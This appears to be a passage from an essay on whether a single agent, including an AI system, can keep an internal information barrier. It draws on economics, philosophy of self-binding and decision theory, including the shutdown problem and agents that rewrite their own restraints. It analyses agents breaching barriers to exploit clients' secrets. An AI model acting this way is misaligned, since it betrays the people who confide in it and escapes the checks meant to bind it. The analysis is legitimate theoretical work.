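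Relying on trust has a further weakness, because $V$ is worth something only if others trust the agent. If nobody does, it has no business to lose, so with no outside penalty it would breach for any gain, which justifies the distrust. If people do trust it, it has a reason to resist small temptations, which justifies their trust, at least with small secrets, so either belief can sustain itself. The outside-held barrier in the table is less vulnerable to this problem, because its expected penalty of 0.5 × 400 would still deter any gain up to 200 if the agent's reputation were worthless.

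The client must decide whether to confide in the agent. The agent's service is worth 10 to him, and he loses 50 if the agent uses his secret against him. If he puts the chance of a breach at $q$, his expected gain from confiding is $10 - 50q$, so he confides only if $q$ is below 0.2.

The person deciding whether to confide in the agent does not need a perfect barrier. Suppose he knows that the self-held barrier fails for any secret worth more than 20 to the agent, but does not know how much his own secret would be worth to it. Confiding is worth 5 to him if one secret in ten is that valuable, so he goes ahead, but −2.5 if one in four is, so he keeps quiet.

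But clients often know roughly how much their secrets are worth. A company planning a huge takeover, for example, knows that any trader would value the news. Such clients would stay away, while those with minor secrets would still come. The agent might then keep its barrier for years because nobody had given it a secret worth exploiting, so its clean record would not show that it could be trusted with one.

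### Why employees are harder to persuade

Suppose a breach would bring a firm 100 but needs two employees, one to pass on the secret and another to trade on it. Each would receive 10 but face an expected penalty of 30, counting the chances of dismissal, a fine and prison. Taking part would leave each 20 worse off, so they refuse, and the firm forgoes the 100.

The firm could secretly pay the employees just over 20 extra each, which would be enough to persuade them. Its payments would total slightly more than 60, leaving it almost 40. The employees' fear of punishment therefore protects the secret only as long as the firm does not compensate them for it. If the expected penalty were 50 each, the firm could not pay them enough to persuade them and still make a profit.

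Economists have long studied secret deals inside organisations. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions among members can greatly affect an organisation's efficiency and can reduce supervision and communication within it. A deal to breach a barrier is hard to make even when both employees would profit from it. The payments may leave a trail, either employee might report the offer, and an employee who is never paid can't sue. These difficulties all exist because the people involved have separate interests and can betray one another.

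In a single agent with unified goals, the part that holds the secret has no career to lose, the part that would use it has no reason to ask for a bribe, and neither would report the other. The breach that was worth less than 40 to the firm after bribes is therefore worth the full 100 to the agent. A penalty on the agent as a whole would still count against that gain, but it would be the only deterrent.

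### Authority on loan

A boss who delegates a decision is in much the same position as the buyer. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision and that no contract can take this power away from her. Formal authority therefore stays at the top. A subordinate's right to decide is "loaned, not owned", and the boss can take it back whenever she dislikes a decision.

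She may still keep a promise not to overrule, if the promise is self-enforcing, meaning that keeping it is in her own interest at the time. Economists call an informal agreement of this kind a relational contract. Let $T$ be the most she could gain by overruling once, $B$ the benefit she gets in each later period from subordinates who believe her, and $i$ the interest rate per period. If overruling once destroys that belief for good, she keeps her promise when

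$$T \leq \frac{B}{i}$$

The right-hand side is the present value of all the later benefits. These might come from staff who put more work into their proposals because they expect the boss to approve them.

Under this condition, the buyer's oath is much more likely to hold than when she had only one contract left. Suppose her renewals desk decides without seeing the reports. The desk is independent only as long as she allows it, since she could fetch a report at any time. Suppose also that she will go on buying indefinitely, with one job per period, and that every supplier hears about it if she forgives a failure. The barrier is worth 4.5 to her on each later job. At an interest rate of 10% per job, losing it would cost her 45, so she does not read a report to gain 1.2.

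She would still read it in an emergency. If replacing one supplier would stop her production line and cost her 60, she would rather give up the 45. Suppliers may still not slack if such emergencies are rare enough to keep the chance of a pardon below one third.

Two features of her case make it easier for her to keep the barrier. Her breach is easier to see than a leak at a bank, since a supplier who fails and keeps his contract knows that she has broken her rule. Her dealings also have no known end. If she and her suppliers knew which renewal decision would be the last, she would have no reason not to look then, and the supplier, expecting this, would slack. She would then have no later good behaviour to protect at the decision before, so she would look there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier decision.

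Baker and colleagues also find that what the boss knows affects how tempted she is to break her promise not to overrule her subordinate. If she knows only that the subordinate's proposals are good on average, she has little reason to reject one, but if she can see that a particular proposal will hurt her, she knows she would gain by rejecting it. Keeping her uninformed therefore makes the promise easier to keep, which is another argument for a barrier. But if she also controls the barrier, she can inform herself, so the barrier helps only if she keeps a promise not to look.

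They also consider formal delegation through divestiture, where the boss sells the division and can no longer overrule it. A bank could do the same with its trading desk. If an agent handed over one of its parts this completely, that part would become a second agent, and the barrier would be between two agents rather than inside one.

### Do the parts of an agent have to agree?

This argument assumes the agent has unified goals. An agent whose parts disagreed might keep its barrier as the bank does, because some part would lose from a breach and could block it.

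In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described agents of this kind. His example is a committee that must agree unanimously before it changes its pizza order. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. It has no fixed preference between the two, but it never pays for a series of changes that brings it back to its original order, so nobody can exploit it. Wentworth argued that any agent whose preferences contain no cycles can be modelled as such a committee, even if it is physically one system.

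A barrier could survive in the same way. If every change needs unanimous consent and removing the barrier would leave one part of the agent worse off, the barrier stays, however much the other parts would gain. If it were removed, the parts that benefited could block any attempt to restore it.

Wentworth later decided that such committees would not last. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members have an incentive to sign a contract that turns them into a single agent with one utility function. The table below keeps the numbers from that paper's example, which again uses pizza toppings, but changes the example to a records office that wants to protect a secret and a sales office that wants to use it.

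| | Utility to records office | Utility to sales office |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier up, old equipment | 2 | 1 |
| Barrier down | 1 | 3 |
| Barrier up, new equipment for both | 3 | 2 |

The agent sometimes gets a chance to change its situation, and it does so only if both offices prefer the change. Both would rather have the barrier with new equipment than with old. But suppose they can get the new equipment only by taking the barrier down for a time. The records office blocks taking it down, and the sales office would block putting it back up, so the agent keeps the barrier with the old equipment.

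The two offices can do better by making a deal in advance. The records office gives up its veto over removing the barrier, and in return the sales office gives up its veto over putting it back with new equipment. Together they then rank new equipment first, the barrier down second and old equipment last. Since the deal might otherwise favour one side, Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide which vetoes lapse. They choose the probabilities so that the middle situation, here the barrier being down, occurs as often on average as before. The only overall change is that new equipment replaces old some of the time, which both offices want.

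The merger doesn't necessarily lead to more breaches on average, but it removes a guarantee. Before the merger, an outsider could count on the records office to block every attempt to remove the barrier. Afterwards, the whole agent may prefer to remove it in some situations.

This deal is like the firm's secret payment to its employees. In both cases, one party can stop the breach, and another gives them something to allow it. Separate interests protect a barrier only if the parties can't make such a deal.

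Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and point out several gaps. The parts must agree about which opportunities are likely to arise, or they may not find terms that suit both. The parts are also shortsighted when they trade but farsighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, or a process such as evolution or training, could have produced this odd combination by shaping the preferences in advance.

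The contract also needs some means of enforcement, because once the barrier is down, the sales office would like to keep it down and break its side of the bargain. The records office therefore has good reason to keep its veto unless the parts can bind themselves, and if they can, the agent as a whole might use the same means to bind itself to the barrier. This makes the claim that divided agents merge by contract hard to reconcile with the claim that an agent cannot make a binding promise to itself. A merger imposed by a designer or by training avoids this objection, because the parts don't have to trust each other.

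### Can an agent leave the question open?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the idea that an agent must settle on one complete ranking. He studies the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI system that does not resist being turned off. He hopes to solve it with an agent that has no preference between certain outcomes.

Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) distinguishes having no preference from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps does not maximise expected utility, because the standard theorems assume that it can compare any two options.

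The usual argument that a rational agent must close the gaps in its preferences is a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes this as a case where an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. For example, an agent might have no preference between keeping a sound barrier and taking it down to use the information behind it. It takes the barrier down. Then it gets the chance to stop using the information and put up a damaged barrier that fewer people trust. It has no preference between these two options either, and it accepts. It has now exchanged a sound barrier for a damaged one, which it considers worse.

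Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up the intact barrier, the agent therefore refuses the damaged one. The policy does not force it to act against any of its preferences, because it had no preference between the damaged barrier and no barrier. He argues that the policy blocks every money pump of this kind, if the agent's strict preferences are consistent and it can foresee its later choices.

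Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed this into a formal reply to Wentworth and Lorell. His agent considers whole plans. It rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than some alternative at an earlier point. He proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, including under uncertainty. It would see that lowering the barrier leads to new equipment, and would not need a contract between its offices to do so.

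He also asks whether such an agent would gradually fill the gaps in its ranking and end up acting as if the ranking were complete. He could settle this only for cases where the agent does not know what choices lie ahead and chance plays no part. In those cases, it doesn't happen as long as no new options appear, and it can happen only to a limited extent if they do.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent settles on one plan when someone switches it on and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answers this sort of worry with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. If the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. That does not show that it preferred the hay, since it could just as well have set off for the water.

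If an agent has no preference between keeping the barrier and removing it, both are permissible, so it may remove it. This is a problem for a client with a secret. Wentworth's committee protects the secret because it leaves things as they are when it lacks a preference. In Thornley's and Petersen's versions, a missing preference allows either choice. Such an agent would also have little reason to protect its lack of preference. If someone altered it to prefer removal, it would then make a choice that it had not objected to beforehand.

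Gaps between preferences are different from conflicts between parts. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a neural network as a collection of subagents and combines their probabilities by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies them together after raising each to a power that reflects the subagent's weight. For some collections, no choice of positive weights makes every subagent better off. This setting differs from a contract about future trades, so the result does not refute Wentworth and Lorell, but it does show that combining the parts of a system need not benefit all of them, and a part that would lose has a reason to resist.

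The theory therefore doesn't establish that every capable agent must have unified goals. Whether existing AI systems have them is a separate, empirical question. But a lack of unity doesn't by itself protect a barrier. Some part of the agent must be worse off after a breach and be able to block it, and the other parts must be unable to compensate it for agreeing or overrule it. A bank's shareholders, staff and compliance officers come closer to meeting these conditions than an agent that merely has gaps in its preferences.

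### An agent that values the barrier itself

An agent can also have perfectly unified goals and still want its barrier. All its parts might value keeping other people's secrets for its own sake, as an honest person may value keeping promises. This would cast doubt on the premise that removing the barrier will at some moment have the higher expected utility.

If the agent values the barrier for its own sake by a fixed amount $k$, it keeps the barrier whenever $g \leq d(F+V) + k$. With $k = 200$, the agent in the table keeps its self-held barrier for gains up to 220 instead of 20, but still removes it for the secret worth 1,000. For any finite $k$, a large enough gain will exceed the threshold.

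To get rid of the threshold, the agent would have to rank the barrier above any amount of other gain. Ordinary expected utility theory rules this out, because its continuity axiom, also called the Archimedean property, implies that a small enough risk to even the most precious thing is worth taking for some ordinary benefit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving up this axiom to solve the shutdown problem. It argues that if the value of obeying a shutdown instruction is added to the value of the robot's task, the robot cannot be both useful and willing to shut down, unless its preference about shutting down depends on what its user wants at the time. It proposes using a lexicographic utility instead, so that the agent compares outcomes by the most important criterion and looks at the next one only if there is a tie.

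An agent that put its barrier first in this way would not breach it for 1,000 or for a million, but it might not be much use for anything else. Almost everything it does could slightly change the chance of an accidental leak. If its first criterion is that the secret stays safe, it will spend its whole budget to cut that chance from 0.0010 to 0.0009, because no other use of the money can outweigh that reduction. Its designers would do better to make the first criterion about the agent's own conduct, for example that it never chooses to open the barrier. Most ordinary actions meet that criterion equally well, so the agent can choose between them on other grounds, though it would then tolerate some accidental leaks.

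A client of this agent would still have to find out what its values were. An agent that gives the barrier absolute priority and one that gives it a value of 200 treat every secret worth less than 220 the same way, and they behave differently only when someone entrusts them with a more valuable one.

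## Can an agent be bound by a rule that only it enforces?

An agent that does not value its barrier for its own sake might still keep it because it once made a rule to do so. Thomas Hobbes (1651) gave a reason to doubt that such a rule binds its maker. He argued in *Leviathan* that a sovereign, meaning the person or assembly that makes a country's laws, does not have to obey them. A sovereign who finds a law troublesome can repeal it, and Hobbes thought that someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. He concluded that no one can be bound to himself alone, because "he that can bind, can release".

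By this reasoning, the buyer's oath never to read a failure report did not bind her, because she could release herself at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* compares such an obligation to a prison with an open gate. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* explain that Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted the maxim but limited it. He held that a citizen can owe duties to the sovereign people because he is only a part of it, but that the people as a whole cannot owe anything to itself. On this view, a bank's adviser can be bound by the bank's barrier because he is only a part of the bank, but an agent in sole charge of its own barrier cannot be bound by it.

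Immanuel Kant found the same difficulty in morality. In the *Doctrine of the elements of ethics* (translated 1996), part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, he wrote that a duty to oneself looks like a contradiction, because whoever imposes an obligation could always release the person under it, and here they are the same person. He still accepted duties to oneself because he thought that without them there would be no duties at all, since even a duty to someone else binds me only through a law that my own reason lays down. As he words it, the contradiction arises only if the self that binds and the self that is bound are the same "in the same sense". Some Kantians have taken this to mean that one part of a person owes the duty to another part. This reading helps little with an agent that has unified goals, because its parts would all agree to the release.

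### Obliged, but not held

In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that nobody has duties to himself. If you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you and can release you by giving up that right. If you had a duty to yourself, you could therefore release yourself from it, but nobody can release himself from an obligation.

Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), argues that people can release themselves from duties they owe themselves. He builds on G. A. Cohen's answer to Hobbes, which is that a sovereign who could repeal a law is still subject to it until he does. Similarly, someone bound with ropes that would fall off at the slightest movement is still tied up until he moves.

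Muñoz also tests Hobbes's claim in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If the diamond means "it is permissible that", the claim becomes

$$\Diamond\Diamond p \rightarrow \Diamond p$$

or, in words, whatever you may make permissible is permissible already. There are everyday counterexamples. You may ask your neighbour Carol to lend you her bicycle, and if she agrees, you may ride it. It doesn't follow that you may ride it without asking.

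So the buyer can be under a real obligation not to read the report. But the obligation applies only while her oath is in force, so she can withdraw the oath and then read the report without violating it. Muñoz concedes that a duty one can waive so easily gives no reason to comply. He argues that a reason against doing something has to keep its force even if one decides to do it, and this one disappears as soon as she decides to read the report.

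Some philosophers have tried to find duties to oneself that cannot be waived. Paul Schofield argues that I cannot release myself from a duty to my future self, because I can't yet take up the point of view from which I will suffer the harm. Muñoz objects that this would forbid me to have a wisdom tooth out for my own later good. Schofield's argument wouldn't help the buyer in any case, because after a failure with only one contract left to award, her future self is better off if she reads the report.

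In *Binding Oneself*, Janis David Schaab disagrees with both of them. He argues that a duty binds someone only if it gives them a reason to comply, and that a duty can give such a reason even if the person could waive it now. If he is right, an agent that cares about its duties has a reason to weigh against temptation. But unless that reason outranks every other, a large enough gain outweighs it, just as it would outweigh the fixed value that an honest agent might place on its barrier.

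Other people deciding whether to rely on the barrier need to know whether the agent will in fact leave it up. The barrier is credible only if the agent is predictably held to it, which is different from being obliged to keep it. A debtor who has fled the country is still obliged to pay, but nobody expects him to. A prisoner whom the state has locked up unjustly has no duty to stay in his cell, but anyone can predict that he will be there tomorrow.

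The buyer could make her promise to the supplier instead of to herself, so that only he could release her. This avoids Hobbes's point about release but makes no practical difference here, because she has promised to drop him if he fails, and once he has failed he will gladly release her. Muñoz discusses a promise of this kind, in which someone offers a ride home from the airport to a person who would happily find another way. He concludes that it gives no reason to provide the ride, only a reason not to abandon the person without asking. A client who has confided a secret, by contrast, would refuse to release the agent, but would have difficulty enforcing the obligation. Hobbes himself thought that agreements with no power behind them were only words, and Abizadeh (2018), in *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics*, reads him as separating reasons of prudence from obligations for which we answer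 to other people. The client has every right to call the agent to account, but he must first find out about the breach and then be able to do something about it.

### Today's plan and tomorrow's choice

Economists mostly leave obligation aside and ask what a person will do. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who divides a fixed stock of consumption over the rest of his life and may reconsider the plan at any time. Strotz showed that he will generally depart from the plan even if nothing unexpected happens, because of how he discounts the future.

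Suppose a person can take a reward of 10 on Tuesday or wait for 15 on Wednesday. He gives full weight to a reward today, a weight of 0.6 to a reward tomorrow and 0.55 to a reward the day after. On Monday he plans to wait, since 0.55 × 15 = 8.25 is more than 0.6 × 10 = 6. On Tuesday the 10 counts in full, while the 15 counts for 0.6 × 15 = 9, so he takes the 10.

His weights fall steeply at first and then slowly. Strotz proved that a person is certain to stick to his plans only if the weight falls by the same proportion for each unit of delay, that is, if a reward $t$ periods away has the weight

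$$\lambda(t) = k^{t}$$

for some constant $k$. He called this the harmony case. With $k = 0.6$, for example, the person already prefers Tuesday's reward on Monday, by 6 to 5.4, and still prefers it on Tuesday, by 10 to 9. He may be impatient, but he is not in conflict with himself.

According to Strotz, someone who knows he will later want to abandon his present plan has two strategies. He can precommit, by removing the later option or arranging a penalty for taking it. Strotz had his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by being paid sooner. Or he can plan consistently, which means rejecting plans he knows he will not follow and choosing the best of those he will.

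An agent with stable goals that discounts at a constant rate is in the harmony case, but it may still need to bind itself when others respond to what they expect it to do. Strotz's consumer is alone, so nobody changes their behaviour because of what he is going to do. The buyer, however, is trying to influence a supplier. She wants the same things before and after the failure, and she may discount the future at a constant rate. Her best choice still changes, because the supplier's effort, which her threat was meant to secure, is now in the past. Most of what people know about self-control concerns inner conflict, which she doesn't have even though she is time-inconsistent.

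### Ulysses and his crew

The economist Thomas Schelling begins *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith brings a hot iron to close the wound. Ahab understands what is at stake but begs them not to do it. They ignore him, and afterwards he bears them no grudge.

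Schelling says that people in such situations act as if two selves were alternately in command, though he leaves open whether there really are two. Usually a person's changing wishes don't conflict in this way. Someone who expects to want a film this evening makes sure his hotel room has a television. Another guest also expects to want the film, so he asks for a room without one. In the first guest, something like a referee treats the present and later wishes fairly. Schelling finds no referee in the second, only selves that take turns, each with strong views about what the other should do. Shefrin and Thaler (1978) had already modelled a single person as an organisation in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*.

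The best-known case of self-binding is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them and drowning. He orders his men to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, and he stops their ears with wax. Strotz opened his paper with lines from the *Odyssey*, and the philosopher Jon Elster made the story his model of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

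Ulysses's ship has an information barrier between Ulysses, who hears the song but can't act on it, and the sailors, who can act but can't hear. Ulysses doesn't enforce this barrier himself. He can't untie the ropes, and the sailors, who could, are separate people who will drown if the ship hits the rocks. They also follow his first order over any later one. Hobbes objected that anyone who binds himself can also release himself, but the objection fails here because only the sailors can release Ulysses.

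Schelling spends much of his lecture on whom helpers should obey when a man asks them to restrain him later, and then later releases them from their promise. In most familiar cases we side with the earlier self, as when a drunk friend who gave us his car keys wants them back. An agent that wants others to rely on its barrier needs a helper who will refuse the later request. If the sailors were parts of Ulysses, shared his goals and could hear the song as he does, they would untie him.

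Some devices work without a helper. Schelling mentions putting the alarm clock across the room, and his *Enforcing rules on oneself* (1985) describes an absent-minded driver who takes an unfamiliar route to work so that the strange surroundings keep reminding him of an errand he has to do on the way. These devices suit someone who is drowsy or forgetful. The buyer is awake and remembers her oath, and she could easily cross the room to read the report.

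### One breach predicts the next

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained how a person might keep to a rule without outside enforcement. In his account, people discount the future as Strotz feared, steeply at first and then more gently, but they resist temptation by treating each choice as a precedent. If a man on a diet eats one cake, he takes it as evidence that he will eat the next one too. He is therefore choosing between all the cakes and the whole benefit of the diet, rather than between one cake and a slightly better week. Ainslie called such resolutions personal rules and saw them as a kind of bargain among a person's successive selves, each of which cooperates only while it expects the later ones to do the same.

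Suppose the person in the Strotz example faces the choice between 10 now and 15 tomorrow again two days later, and gives a reward three days away a weight of 0.5. The table compares this person with someone whose weights fall by a constant 40% a day.

| Value on the day of the first choice | Weights 1, 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 | Constant rate: 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 |
|---|---|---|
| Give in, first choice alone | 10 | 10 |
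| Wait, first choice alone | 9 | 9 |
| Give in both times | 10 + 5.5 = 15.5 | 10 + 3.6 = 13.6 |
| Wait both times | 9 + 7.5 = 16.5 | 9 + 3.24 = 12.24 |

Both people give in to temptation if they consider only the first choice. If the first person believes that he will do next time whatever he does now, he compares a total of 15.5 for giving in with 16.5 for waiting, so he waits. The second person still gives in however many choices he adds together, because each later choice repeats the first on a smaller scale.

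Ainslie's mechanism therefore needs a self divided over time. The present self gives up something it wants in exchange for restraint by later selves, which it values and cannot otherwise count on. An agent with stable goals and a constant discount rate has no reason to bargain, since its later selves will do what it would want anyway. If it also knows its own goals, it learns nothing about its future behavior from opening the barrier once, because it already knows when it will open it. A dieter is unsure what sort of person he is, so eating the cake gives him evidence about whether he will resist next time.

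An agent that is uncertain about its own goals could be in the dieter's position and might keep a barrier for the same reason. But the precedent is only as firm as the agent's view of what counts as the same case. People are good at finding exceptions, such as birthdays, and a secret worth fifty times any earlier one would be easy to treat as one.

If clients hear of a breach and stop trusting the agent, the lapse has consequences even for an agent that knows itself well. In the payoff model, this is the loss of future trust, which comes from other people's reactions.

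### The case for sticking to the plan

All of this assumes that a rational agent will do whatever is best from where it now stands, unless something stops it. Several philosophers and decision theorists reject this assumption. If they are right, the buyer can keep to its own rule without any external constraint.

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he distinguished three ways of dealing with a plan that one will later want to abandon. A myopic chooser adopts the plan and then abandons it. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and settles for a plan she will keep to, which is Strotz's consistent planning. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because it was the best plan and she has adopted it. She does not later evaluate the rest of the plan as if she had never adopted it.

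McClennen defends resolute choice by its results. On the earlier figures, a sophisticated buyer gets 14 from the job because she and the supplier both know that she will read the report. A resolute buyer whom the supplier believes gets 18.5, though she gives up 1.2 if the job fails. Both buyers want the same things, but the resolute one gets more of them without paying for regulators or penalties. If rationality is supposed to help an agent achieve its goals, it is hard to see why it should require the method that predictably achieves them less well.

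David Gauthier reached a similar view about dealings between people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves him best at each choice. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements that benefit him, even when he could gain by breaking them, as long as he expects the other side to keep them too. Gauthier argues that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because others leave known opportunists out of their arrangements. Hobbes had made a version of this argument in an earlier chapter of *Leviathan*, against the fool who sees no reason to keep his word. He wrote that someone who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join a society only through the other members' error, and cannot sensibly rely on such errors for his safety.

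Updateless policies take the idea furthest. Wei Dai proposed an updateless decision theory on the forum LessWrong in 2009. An ordinary agent that has learned $e$ picks the act $a$ with the highest $EU(a \mid e)$. An updateless agent instead picks a whole policy $\pi$, which assigns an act to everything it might learn, and judges the policy by the probabilities it had before learning anything:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w)\,U(w,\pi)$$

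Here $w$ is a way the world might be, and $U(w,\pi)$ is how well things go in that world for an agent with policy $\pi$, including how others respond to the policy. The agent then does what the policy prescribes given what it has learned. An updateless agent still uses information, for example when its policy is to stop at red lights and drive on at green ones. It only refuses to use information in ways it would have ruled out beforehand.

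An updateless buyer could do without her barrier. She could read every report, use it in her engineering drawings, and decide on the renewal as though she had never seen it. The third strategy of Teichman and colleagues, a rule to ignore what one already knows, would be as reliable for her as never having known it.

The usual objection is that a good plan may contain a bad step. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but that this does not make the later act rational. After the failure, the buyer could keep everything her oath has already brought her and have the 1.2 as well. A defender of resolute choice replies that a buyer who reasons like this would never have had the supplier's effort. The critic answers that she already has it. Neither can persuade the other, because they disagree about whether to judge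 the act or the policy that leads to it.

The supplier need not settle that dispute, since he cares only about what she will do. But the answer affects how long the disposition will last. An agent that can alter itself has a motive to remove its restraint if it regards that restraint as a mistake, but not if it regards it as rational. So if McClennen, Gauthier and Dai are right about rationality, a self-held barrier can be stable in an agent with perfectly unified goals.

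### What the plan has to survive

The agent must have the policy before the temptation arrives. If the buyer becomes resolute when a failure report is already on her desk, she gains nothing on this job, because the supplier has already decided how hard to work. An ordinary maximiser that could rewrite itself would have good reason to become resolute about future contracts but not about this one. The same applies to a client's secret. Before an agent knows the secret, its best policy may be to protect whatever clients tell it, since that is how it gets clients. If it chooses its policy after learning that the secret is worth 1,000, the best policy is to use it. An updateless agent avoids this by choosing as if it had not yet learned anything, even if it was never actually in that position, but someone must have built or trained it to reason that way.

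A policy chosen so early may also be a bad one. Strotz thought people precommit so rarely mainly because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. The buyer can allow for emergencies she foresees, as long as the supplier's chance of a pardon stays below one third, but not for possibilities she hasn't thought of or whose probability she has misjudged. Suppose this supplier takes such pride in his work that he would do his best whatever she did. Her rule then leaves her 1.2 worse off after a failure and gains her nothing. She would be sensible to drop a rule that rests on a mistake, but after any failure she could tell herself that this supplier would have worked hard anyway. If she may revise the policy when it seems mistaken, she can therefore give in to the temptation to pardon him and call it a correction, but if she may not, she has to keep the policy even when it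 really is mistaken.

The supplier can also commit first, by letting her know before she fixes her policy that he will slack whatever she does. Her threat can then no longer improve his work, so she may as well read the reports, and he gets 9.2 instead of the 7 he would get by working under her threat. Each of them therefore does better by committing first and avoiding hearing what the other has committed to, which decision theorists call a commitment race. If both commit at once, he slacks, she drops him after any failure, and both do worse than if he had worked. Updatelessness alone does not determine how an agent should treat another agent that committed first.

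Even a well-chosen policy has its effect through other people's beliefs. Gauthier accepted this. He assumed that people are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly. A simplified version of his calculation shows how much depends on it. Let $b$ be what an agent earns from a client's business and $g$ what it could gain by misusing his secret. Clients trust a constrained agent with probability $p$ and mistakenly trust an opportunist with probability $q$. If an opportunist suffers no penalty afterwards, being constrained pays only when

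$$p\,b > q\,(b+g)$$

With $b = 10$ and $g = 20$, clients must be more than three times as likely to trust the constrained agent as the opportunist. If they trust the constrained agent nine times in ten, they must trust the opportunist less than three times in ten. For a secret worth 1,000, they must trust the opportunist less than 0.9% of the time. Outsiders therefore need to be better at telling the two agents apart when the temptation is greater.

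The supplier has the same difficulty with the buyer's oath, because any buyer can swear it. Suppose some buyers are resolute and the rest will read the report after a failure and pardon him with probability 0.8. He works only if his overall chance of a pardon is below one third, which requires more than 58% of the buyers who swear the oath to be resolute. If he believes fewer are, he slacks for all of them. A resolute buyer then gets 14 from the job like everyone else, and gives up a further 1.2 each time she keeps her oath after a failure.

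## Can the part that runs the barrier avoid knowing what is behind it?

Even an agent that everyone trusted to keep its barrier would have to decide what to block. The buyer's engineers need to know why jobs fail, but the renewals desk must not find out, so some part of her firm has to act as gatekeeper and sort the reports. In a bank, the gatekeepers are compliance officers, who have their own careers to protect. In a single agent, the gatekeeper has the same goals as every other part, and it often has to read an item to know whether to let it through.

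### Sorting a seller's papers

Suppose an agent wants to buy a workshop that is worth 110 to it. One part of the agent, the negotiator, will make a single offer, which the owner accepts or refuses. The owner's reserve price, the lowest he will accept, depends on how much his bank wants back from him, and is equally likely to be 40 or 70. If the negotiator doesn't know which, it offers 70. The owner always accepts that, so the agent gains 40. An offer of 40 would gain 70, but only half the time, for an average gain of 35.

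Before the owner has heard from his bank, the agent asks him to share his business papers as they come in. One is a guarantee on the machinery, which will save the agent 6 if it learns of the guarantee in time, and another will be the bank's letter. The agent promises that its gatekeeper will pass on whatever the negotiator needs and hold back anything that reveals the reserve price.

Now suppose the gatekeeper judges each paper by its content and by how much it would help the agent. It never forwards the bank's letter, but the papers also include a magazine article about a similar workshop that sold for 40. The gatekeeper forwards the article when the letter shows a reserve price of 40, because a low offer will then succeed, and holds it back when the price is 70. The negotiator offers 40 if it gets the article and 70 if it doesn't. Its offers therefore match the owner's reserve price, even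 though it has read nothing about his finances.

In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser describes a weak kind of disregard, in which someone has a piece of information but would act the same way whatever its content. The agent does not disregard the letter even in this weak sense.

The agent could instead give its gatekeeper a rule fixed in advance, such as forwarding everything from the machine makers and nothing from anyone else. The gatekeeper then needs to read only the sender's name. But the rule blocks the guarantee if it arrives through the bank, and it lets through a machine maker's letter that mentions the owner would settle for 40.

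| How the gatekeeper sorts | Negotiator's offer | Agent's average gain | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner shares no papers | 70 | 40 | 15 |
| By content, to the agent's advantage | Matches the reserve price | 61 | 0 |
| By a fixed rule that passes the guarantee | 70 | 46 | 15 |
| By a fixed rule that blocks the guarantee | 70 | 40 | 15 |

The agent would never collect the 61, because an owner who expects the gatekeeper to sort this way keeps his papers to himself. If the gatekeeper uses its judgement, the agent's conduct depends on information the barrier was supposed to keep from influencing it. But if the gatekeeper follows a fixed rule, it will sometimes block information the agent needs and pass information it should block.

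A better rule can reduce these errors. The agent could tell its gatekeeper to forward every guarantee, whoever sent it, and to delete any sentence that mentions a price. The gatekeeper would then have to read everything, which does no harm as long as what reaches the negotiator does not vary with the reserve price. But someone has to think of each refinement beforehand, and the original problem returns whenever the rule leaves a decision to the gatekeeper.

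### Would a sandbox help?

Martín Soto, who works on decision theory for AI systems, described a general form of this dilemma in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a LessWrong post. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond better to its situation, but others who foresee the dependence may exploit it. Soto argued that the agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because the procedure for deciding would itself depend on all the information, and the agent would already have lost the advantage of not using it. If the procedure didn't depend on the information, the agent would just be following an updateless policy, one chosen before the information arrived.

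One commenter thought good design could avoid this problem. An agent might flag a fact to be ignored in some situations. Or it could think in a "cognitive sandbox", a sealed-off process that returns only results that are true and useful in the present situation. If the process came across something harmful to know, it would return nothing, and the agent would move on without asking why. The commenter agreed that it is hard to know when to ignore something, but thought that ignoring it would be easy.

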